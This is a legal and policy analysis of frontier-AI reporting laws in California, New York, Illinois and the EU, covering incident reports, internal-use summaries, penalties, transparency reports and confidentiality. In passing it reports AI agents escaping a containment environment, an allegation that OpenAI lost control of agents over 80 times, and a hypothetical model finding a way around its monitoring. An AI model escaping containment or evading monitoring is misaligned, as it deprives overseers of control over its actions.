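OES must review incident reports from developers. The law does not require it to review internal-use summaries, though it would presumably read them. Legislative analysts expected the office's work under the act to cost perhaps a few million dollars a year, depending mostly on how many staff it needed.

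Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are filing these summaries. A developer has to give OES its schedule but doesn't have to publish it, and OES does not appear to have published a count of those it has received. OES's annual reports, which start on 1 January 2027, will cover critical safety incidents but not summaries. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

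A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for any of the following:

- failing to send a required summary
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- failing to comply with its own framework

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. If each missed filing is a separate violation, a developer that ignored the duty for a year could be fined up to $4 million on the default quarterly schedule, or $1 million on a yearly one. The business groups called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, but legislators did not grant this.

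These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The company with $400 million in revenue has to report a critical safety incident but faces no civil penalty under this part of the law if it doesn't.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and that office has to find out about a violation first. It would most likely learn of a missing or misleading summary from an employee. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from this protection.

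Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Separately, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

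### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would cover the stages at which both of OpenAI's containment failures happened. But OES would learn more only if developers also had to report what their monitoring found, including near misses. Ziosi likewise writes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

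SB 53's built-in review covers the law's definitions rather than these questions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. The department could suggest replacing the compute threshold with a test of capabilities, or lowering the revenue threshold so that the company with $400 million in revenue would have to file summaries.

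The Legislature would have to pass any such change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers were covered, but the September 2025 amendments removed that power. The required review also doesn't cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine whether OES hears about events like the Hugging Face hack.

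## New York's registration and internal-use summaries

New York's RAISE Act takes most of its wording from California's SB 53, including the duty to send a state office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Unlike California's law, it also requires large frontier developers to register, and it gives the state more control over when they submit the summaries. Governor Hochul signed the bill amending the Act, S. 8828, on 27 March 2026. The companion Assembly bill, A. 9449, has the same wording.

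### The disclosure statement

Under section 1428, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the administering office's costs. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement has to identify:

- the developer, with every name under which it does business
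- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State
- its owners: for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the preceding five years, but for a publicly traded one, only holders of 50% or more
- a main contact, who answers questions from public authorities, and two further contacts

The registration form identifies the developer but doesn't cover its models or what they can do. The developer of the hypothetical Model X might list a headquarters in San Francisco, an office in Manhattan, two founders who own 12% and 8%, a fund that sold its 6% stake in 2024, and three lawyers. These entries would stay the same if the company started training a model ten times larger or found that Model X could help someone design a virus.

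Developers have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. A company that bought Model X would therefore have to file a statement with the office, but the required items still wouldn't include anything about the model.

Registration can reveal more about a new developer than about an established one. A firm with $600 million in revenue that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to register. It becomes one when it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, and if any of that work happens in New York, it needs a statement on file from the first day. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. If an unfamiliar name appeared in May 2027, readers could reasonably guess that the company was training its first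 very large model. However, the law sets no deadline for adding a company to the list.

The office could make the form more useful by asking how many frontier models a company has in training. Section 1428 arguably allows this, because it requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A company might argue that the four listed items are exhaustive, but the quoted phrase would then add very little.

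### Models with no connection to New York

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York State. This limit matters mainly for internal use, because a chatbot released on the open internet will have users in New York unless its developer blocks them.

Suppose a developer trains Model X in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco use it. The developer can leave Model X out of its summaries to New York, even if the developer has registered there because of an older chatbot. Once engineers in its Manhattan office start using Model X, the model is plausibly operating partly in New York. The case is harder if an employee working from home in Buffalo sends requests to a server in Texas. The computation happens in Texas, but the employee is directing the model's work from New York, and "in part" is a broad phrase. The developer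 could avoid the question by blocking access from New York until release.

The Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

### Who sets the schedule for summaries

As in California, the default is a summary every three months, and the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule as long as it informs OES, but under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer in New York has to request one and the office has to agree.

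If a developer wanted to file only once a year, California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable. New York's office could refuse the schedule, and would then learn of a new model within three months of the assessment. New York's law sets no deadline for the office's answer, but a delay hurts only the developer, because the three-month default applies until the two sides agree.

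Because the office must agree to a different schedule, it can also bargain over the terms. It could accept yearly summaries if the developer also files within a week of starting to use any new model, which would be earlier than the default requires. But it can't use this provision to require earlier filing from a developer that is content to file quarterly. As in California, that developer can still release a model before its next summary is due.

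The first summaries will probably be due around the end of March 2027, three months after the law takes effect. New York exempts them from its public-records law, but the office may pass them to other public authorities and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform financial regulators already use. It notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

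### Incident reports within 72 hours

New York uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but gives frontier developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point matters because a company controls when it makes a formal determination. Hochul mentioned only the determination in her December 2025 signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. JD Supra shows that the version she signed that month already had the reasonable-belief test, and legislators kept it.

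A court would probably reject a developer's argument that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, because that reading would leave the reasonable-belief test without any effect. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as in California.

If New York's law had been in force when OpenAI's containment failure occurred on 20 September 2026, and the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 23 September. Training was still on hold then, so New York officials could have asked questions before it resumed. California's longer deadline fell after the pause. But the incident probably didn't meet either state's definition of a reportable incident, in which case neither deadline would have applied.

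The office may also accept incident reports made under a federal law or guidance document whose standards are at least as strict. A developer that reports this way must send the office a copy when it sends the report to the federal authorities. From 1 January 2028, the office will publish yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents, starting a year later than California.

### Penalties

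Under A. 9449, New York's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, prohibited false statements and failures to follow the developer's own safety framework. If each missed filing is a separate violation, a developer that skipped four quarterly summaries could owe up to $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this provision sets no civil penalty for them.

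After notice and a hearing, the office can penalize an unregistered developer without going to court. It can impose $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. It can charge the same daily amount while a developer fails to correct false information. A full year without registration would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company the duty covers. The Attorney General could probably seek another $1 million, because the statement is a document the law requires developers to transmit.

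### Rules and forms so far

The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that on 21 September Hochul announced the appointment of Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director and the office's first full-time employee. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and EconoTimes reports that large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Attorney General's new enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November.

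DIGIT does not appear to have issued any rules since the portal opened, likely in part because its power to make them also begins on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples given of such requirements are information after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

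DIGIT could use this power to specify what an internal-use summary must contain, or to require one within days of a model's first internal use. It might even require notice of a large training run, as the EU does, since the list of examples isn't exhaustive. The preceding sentence authorises the office to make rules, so a developer would have a fairly weak argument that the office can only "consider" requirements, not impose them. The office would find it much harder to justify a rule prohibiting a release, because the power is about reporting and publication, and legislators had just deleted such a prohibition from the Act.

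### The version that Hochul signed in 2025

The central rule of the original RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons.

The duty to test was part of a wider duty to have a written safety and security protocol before deployment. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to keep records of its tests and send the protocol to two state bodies.

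| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main compute test for a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Testing before deployment | The protocol must set out the tests | The developer's framework must describe how it assesses risks |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No direct prohibition |
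| Incidents without actual harm | Several kinds, if they show an increased risk | Only certain kinds of deception |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and internal-use summaries | No | Yes |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains the change to the compute test, which now covers models even if they become cheap to train. At half of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million hours on H100 chips. At $1.50 an hour, the run would cost $84 million, which is below the original test's spending threshold, but it would use enough compute to meet the new one. But because the original test measured a developer's size by its spending on compute, it could have covered a start-up that trained a huge model with investors' money. The new revenue test excludes such a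 start-up from the registration and summary requirements.

The original definition of an incident was also much wider. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, unauthorised use of a model, and a model acting without a user's request. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying, because OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. Narayan notes that most of them were instances of an internal research model the public had never been able to use. Under the amended definition, the case for reporting the attack is as doubtful as it is in California.

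The amendments weakened or removed other protections. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original penalties as $10 million and $30 million, ten times the present ones. National Law Review describes an original ban on retaliation against employees who reported a substantial risk of critical harm to the developer or the Attorney General. The amended article has no such ban, so employees have to rely on other laws.

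The amendment both reduced and expanded what New York can learn about models before release. It dropped the requirement for early reports of near misses and added one for regular summaries about models in internal use.

The original may have been in force briefly. Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026) lists the original text as effective from 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. Nobody seems to have enforced it in that time.

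### The case for and against the amendment

Davis Polk notes that Hochul made the changes a condition of her approval. In the signing memo that Davis Wright Tremaine published, she called them "clarifications" and wrote that frameworks with standardised criteria would promote transparency. The ban on release was unclear. A developer facing a $10 million penalty could not know in advance how much risk a court would call unreasonable, and no agreed test measures the chance that a model will contribute to 100 deaths. Negligence law also relies on reasonableness, but courts have defined that word through many cases about ordinary accidents.

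Vagueness is a better reason to rewrite the bar than to delete it. Legislators could have named dangerous capabilities, or required a developer to show that its safeguards met a published standard. Under the amended Act, a developer whose tests reveal a serious risk can release the model as long as it follows its own framework, publishes the required summaries and doesn't mislead anyone. Releasing the model is a violation if the framework rules out release at that level of risk, but the developer wrote the framework and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could arguably relax a limit, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

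Hochul also wanted New York and California to have a common benchmark, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Common rules save developers work because one framework can serve both states. IAPP also attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, still said the law had "raised the floor".

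Another criticism of the original version was that it gave the state's executive too much power at the legislature's expense. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* pointed to the authority of the Attorney General and state agencies. The amendment only partly addresses this. It cuts the penalties and removes the open-ended bar on release, but it creates an office that can write further reporting rules.

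The federal government objects to state AI laws in general. A White House official told Spangler in September that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, while Hochul called President Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". New York may move back towards stricter rules. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would give regulators more authority to examine models during development, require independent audits and possibly limit developers' computing resources.

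### Illinois and independent audits

According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), Illinois's Senate Bill 315 was signed in July 2026 and starts to apply in 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. It is unclear whether the law requires any filing before a particular release, and an annual audit doesn't have to precede one. If auditors finished in March 2028, a developer could start training a new model in April, release it in October and still have five months until the next audit.

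## Reports that must be public by the time of release

California's and New York's laws also require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," the deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. New York borrowed the wording from California, as *The RAISE Act* (2026) notes, so one report can satisfy both states. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the main change for developers will be that the state's attorney general can also sue them for violating this requirement.

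### What developers must publish

The California Legislature lists seven items that every frontier developer must publish, whatever its revenue:

- the address of its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

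None of these items concerns the model's dangers. Suppose the company with $400 million in revenue finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Its report would be complete if it gave the website, a contact address and the release date, and said that the model writes English and Spanish text for chemistry research and is for adults only. The company must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to mention it. It would face no civil penalty for publishing nothing. Legislators added this less stringent report for developers below the $500 million threshold when they amended the bill in September 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

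A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, made under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model

These summaries are much more useful, but the developer controls much of their content. It may not have to include alarming results from a test that an engineer ran outside the framework's procedures. It must describe the part that outside evaluators played, but it can report that it used none. It can also redact some information, such as trade secrets.

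A developer can meet all these requirements in a system card, the document many AI companies already published with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Neither law requires any office to review the report or requires the developer to send it to a state office, so state officials may first see it when the public does.

### What "concurrently" means

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases the deadline as before or at the time of deployment. A developer can therefore post the report at the same moment it opens the model to the public.

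OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and published the system card on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A hospital's security staff could have learned from the card that the model might be able to automate attacks on networks like theirs, but no earlier than the release date. OpenAI also announced $10 million in credits for work on cyber defences with the release.

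Developers may adjust a model's safeguards until shortly before launch, so a report due earlier could describe a version that is never released. But a report due at launch can leave the public no time to read it beforehand. A developer could publish its main conclusions a week ahead and correct them at launch. The extra reading time matters most for models with open weights, which the developer can't take back.

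Giving a model to partners counts as deployment unless the main purpose of sharing it is to develop or evaluate the model. The report can therefore be due before the public release. For example, if a developer licenses a model to a bank on 1 July and releases it to the public on 1 September, the report is due on 1 July. If the bank is mainly testing the model for the developer, the report is due on 1 September.

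Project Glasswing was probably a deployment of Claude Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic's report was due in April, when the partners got access.

An early report also has to give the model's release date, and neither law defines "release". If the word means the public launch, the developer of Model X has to reveal in July that it plans to launch in September. If it means the first deployment, the developer only has to give the date on which the bank got the model, and can keep the launch date secret.

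### Who decides that a version is "substantially modified"

Suppose the developer releases Model X in September, improves it with more reinforcement learning in November and connects it to customers' email in December. Neither law specifies which of these changes would require a new report.

Large frontier developers make that decision first, because their frameworks must describe how they determine when a model has changed enough. They might use the rise in a model's score on hacking tests, the amount of extra training compute or a safety committee's judgement, and they must then follow the method they described. No official has to approve the method in advance, but the Attorney General could argue in court that a very lenient one doesn't fit the word "substantially".

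OpenAI does not explain how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified" in the May 2026 version of its Frontier Governance Framework. The closest passage is about the Model Reports that OpenAI prepares under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the model's risks, such as further training that has materially changed what the model can do. OpenAI could argue that this rule covers California too, since the framework treats the Model Report and the transparency report as the same document. However, it limits the rule to models subject to the EU AI Act. The lack of a test may be harder to defend in New York, where state law requires frameworks to describe these matters "in detail".

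Ten updates that each raise a model's hacking score by three points might all be too minor to need a report, although together they raise it by 30. A sensible framework would compare each new version with the last one that had a report. Smaller frontier developers aren't required to have a framework, so they can decide case by case whether an update needs a report, without writing down a test.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex system card

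The report requirements apply to GPT-5.3-Codex only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and participants in the later dispute over the model assume that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains the following material on the model's use and risks.

| Requirement | Who must meet it | Matching part of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | All frontier developers | Publication date of 5 February 2026, the day of release |
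| Intended uses | All frontier developers | Long-running coding tasks that involve research and tools |
| Restrictions or conditions | All frontier developers | Default limits on network access and on which files the model can edit, which users can relax |
| Risk assessments | Large developers | Four biology tests and three hacking tests |
| Results | Large developers | Scores, comparisons with earlier models or human experts, and "High" ratings in both areas |
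| Outside evaluators | Large developers | Credits to organisations that helped make the biology tests |
| Other steps under the framework | Large developers | The safeguards that OpenAI's framework attaches to a "High" rating |

CVE-Bench, one of three hacking tests OpenAI uses, measures whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, compared with 87% for its predecessor, and was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI explained that passing all three doesn't prove that a model has "High" capability, because the tests leave out some of the difficulties of attacking a well-defended network. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating because it could not rule out the capability.

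On the biology tests, the model did worse than the median expert on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures but better on a virology test. A developer could probably meet the legal requirement with a much shorter summary that left out such differences.

The credits are only weak evidence of outside evaluation. Gryphon Scientific helped write one set of biology questions, and SecureBio supplied 350 virology questions, but supplying questions isn't the same as evaluating the model. A reader would want to know whether anyone outside OpenAI ran tests and how much access they had.

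OpenAI included some material that the laws don't require, such as a description of how it trained the model not to overwrite users' changes to their files. Losing those changes would be a serious problem for a programmer, but it is far from a catastrophic risk.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the group, the framework required special safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

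OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. It said, as it had in the system card, that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed.

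Nolan reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The company assumed that the model might have high hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it accepted indirect tests as enough evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

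This doesn't establish a violation. The framework could set different standards of proof for the two abilities, and finishing a long coding task isn't necessarily the same as long-range autonomy. But OpenAI's position would have been stronger if it had clarified the rule before applying it to a model ready for release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. If the card's explanation materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

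### The complaint about missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made another complaint in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework set out risk tiers for cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fit legal requirements.

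The missing tiers may matter little for cyber offence. OpenAI defines Tier 2 in almost the same words it uses for a "High" rating in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, so a reader who knows the rating can largely work out the tier. The company also wrote that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and didn't expressly promise to publish them. Manipulation isn't on the states' list of catastrophic risks, so the transparency report doesn't have to cover it.

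The complaint is stronger on loss of control, which is on that list. OpenAI wrote in its legal framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. If OpenAI assessed the risk under the legal framework, it had to publish a summary and the results. If it made no such assessment, it may have failed to follow that framework.

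OpenAI could give a partial answer by saying that it assesses whether its models can improve AI systems, including themselves, which the framework treats as one possible source of loss of control. The answer would be partial because a model could evade its developer's control without being able to improve itself. California also requires a public summary, so putting the assessment in a confidential Model Report for the EU's AI Office would not be enough.

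### Official action

No official is publicly known to have ruled on either complaint. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. When the office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

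Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

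The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could publish an accurate transparency report on a released model without listing those incidents, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results but doesn't require an account of incidents during development.

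## Confidentiality and trade secrets

Anyone can read a transparency report, but most of what developers file with the authorities before release is confidential. Four separate protections can apply to a document:

- A public-records exemption lets an agency refuse when a journalist, or anyone else, asks for a copy.
- An access limit controls which officials may read it.
- A sharing limit controls which other public bodies may receive it.
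- A redaction right lets a developer black out parts of a document it has to publish.

A filing can have one of these protections without the others. Suppose a developer sends OES a summary saying that Model X found a way around its monitoring during internal use. The records exemption lets OES refuse a reporter's request for the summary. It doesn't by itself stop OES from posting the summary online, because exemptions in California's and New York's public-records laws generally allow agencies to withhold records without requiring them to. It also doesn't stop an official from reading the summary out of curiosity or emailing it to another department.

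| Protection | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Case by case | Yes | Probably, despite a drafting error |
| Limit on who may read internal-use filings | General duty of secrecy | Staff with a "specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" |
| Who else may receive them | EU and national authorities, and some foreign regulators | Unclear | Any governmental entity |
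| Redaction of published documents | Yes, under the Code of Practice | Yes | Yes |

### The EU's confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the general confidentiality rule, which binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as a contractor who tests a model for the AI Office. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as public security and the Commission's own investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The Act does not restrict developers' filings to staff who need to see them, but the EU treaties forbid Commission staff to reveal companies' secrets, even after they leave the Commission.

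Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply Article 78's confidentiality rules to what developers supply under those articles, including technical documentation and incident reports. Article 52 has no such provision for the threshold notice, but Article 78 still covers the notice because the Commission obtains it while carrying out its tasks.

Article 52's only confidentiality clause, in paragraph 6, requires the European Commission to publish its list of systemic-risk models without violating intellectual property rights, trade secrets or confidential business information. If a developer notified the Commission in March about a model due to launch in September, and the Commission listed it immediately, rivals would learn about the launch six months early. Until the launch, the developer could reasonably call the model's existence confidential business information, which is a broader category than trade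 secrets. So even a complete list, which the Commission doesn't yet seem to have published, might include few unreleased models.

The EU also has a public-records law, Regulation 1049/2001, which lets any EU citizen or resident request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

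Article 78 doesn't cancel this right. In similar overlaps, the Court of Justice has required the institutions to apply both sets of rules compatibly. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), it let the Commission presume that the documents in a cartel file were confidential, without examining each one. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), it upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how the release would harm it.

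A Model Report resembles a document in a cartel file because the AI Office might use it to investigate the developer, but it also resembles a clinical study because it is a company's evidence that its product is safe. The cartel comparison seems better while an investigation is open. If none is open, a requester would have a fair chance of getting some of the test results, especially once the model is on the market. No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for access to a filing under the AI Act.

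Article 78 leaves EU and national authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. They may give confidential information to a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If the AI Office learned that Model X could disable power grids, it could alert the German authorities at once, but it could not forward the developer's confidential report to California regulators without such an arrangement.

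The Act doesn't require developers to publish their risk reports. Signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective if published.

### California: strict access and an unclear power to share

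California exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports from its public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must also take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a "specific need to know". This limit arguably applies to some incident reports too, because an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

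The sharing rule lets OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The next subdivision, on public records, lists all three kinds of document, so a developer could argue that legislators deliberately left summaries out of the sharing rule.

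OES could argue that it may still share the summaries. Permission to share two kinds of report doesn't expressly forbid sharing another. California's general public-records law lets an agency pass confidential records to another agency that agrees to keep them confidential, without losing the exemption. And the need-to-know rule refers to "personnel", not only to OES's own. These arguments are fairly convincing for sharing with the Attorney General, who alone can sue over a misleading summary and could probably subpoena a copy from the developer anyway. They are much less convincing for sharing with legislators who want to see how the law is working.

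The gap could matter when a summary reveals a danger before any incident has occurred. Suppose a summary describes an internal model unusually good at designing pathogens. OES would want to show it to experts in the state's health department. If the model had already caused a critical safety incident, OES could clearly send them the incident report. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the arguments above to share the summary, or ask the experts a general question that doesn't reveal it.

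The annual reports of OES and the Attorney General leave out the same document. From January 2027, the Attorney General will report on whistleblower complaints in anonymised and aggregated form.

A federal contract can allow a developer to withhold information from OES altogether. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer adapted Model X for the Defense Department under a contract that barred it from discussing the work, the developer could leave that work out of its summary. New York's law has no matching clause.

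The right to redact applies only to documents a developer publishes, such as its framework and transparency reports. The bill's author presented this right as a way to protect intellectual property, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer may remove material as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

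No official approves redactions beforehand. A developer could write that it had removed two sentences on how its monitoring detects hidden messages because they would help an attacker avoid detection. A reader could then judge whether that reason made sense. A reader would learn almost nothing from "We have removed commercially sensitive material", and the Attorney General could argue that this statement fails to describe or justify the redaction.

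### New York: a clear power to share and a wrong section number

New York copied California's redaction rule but changed the rules on access and sharing. Under S. 8828, the office must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to staff "authorized to know" about internal use. This wording is a little looser than California's, because a manager could authorise a whole team without deciding whether each member needs a particular summary.

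Unlike California's OES, New York's office has an express power to send summaries to "other governmental entities". The law doesn't limit this to New York agencies, so the office could send a summary to a federal department or to OES, though OES may not be able to send its own summaries to New York. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share a report, while New York's officials may consider those risks at their discretion.

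A report that the office passes on is exempt from New York's public-records law. The exemption covers a copy held by the state's Attorney General, but it doesn't bind other states. If the office sent a summary to a Texas agency, Texas law would normally determine whether the public could get it. Narayan's proposal for a secure channel between states therefore depends partly on what protection each recipient can offer.

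The exemption for the original filings appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449* has the same wrong number. The mistake probably came from copying California's law, which puts the duty to send summaries in the same section as the framework and the transparency report. New York moved the duty into the next section, apparently without updating the cross-reference.

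The exemption probably still covers the summaries, although a journalist could argue otherwise, and New York courts read exemptions from the public-records law narrowly. Section 1421 requires a framework that describes how the developer assesses the risk from internal use, so a summary can be a report of assessments made "pursuant to" that section. The law also tells the office to let developers submit summaries "confidentially". On the journalist's reading, a copy in the Attorney General's files could be exempt while the original was not, which legislators can hardly have wanted. They could remove the doubt by correcting one number before the first summaries arrive in 2027.

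The registration filing has no exemption of its own, so someone could request the full disclosure statement, including the names of investors who own 5% of a private company. To withhold those names, the office would have to use a general exemption, such as the one for information whose disclosure would cause substantial injury to a company's competitive position.

### What makes information a trade secret

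Neither California's nor New York's AI law defines a trade secret. Under California's general definition, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar definition. New York courts still use an older one from the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. That definition covers information that a business uses continuously and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it.

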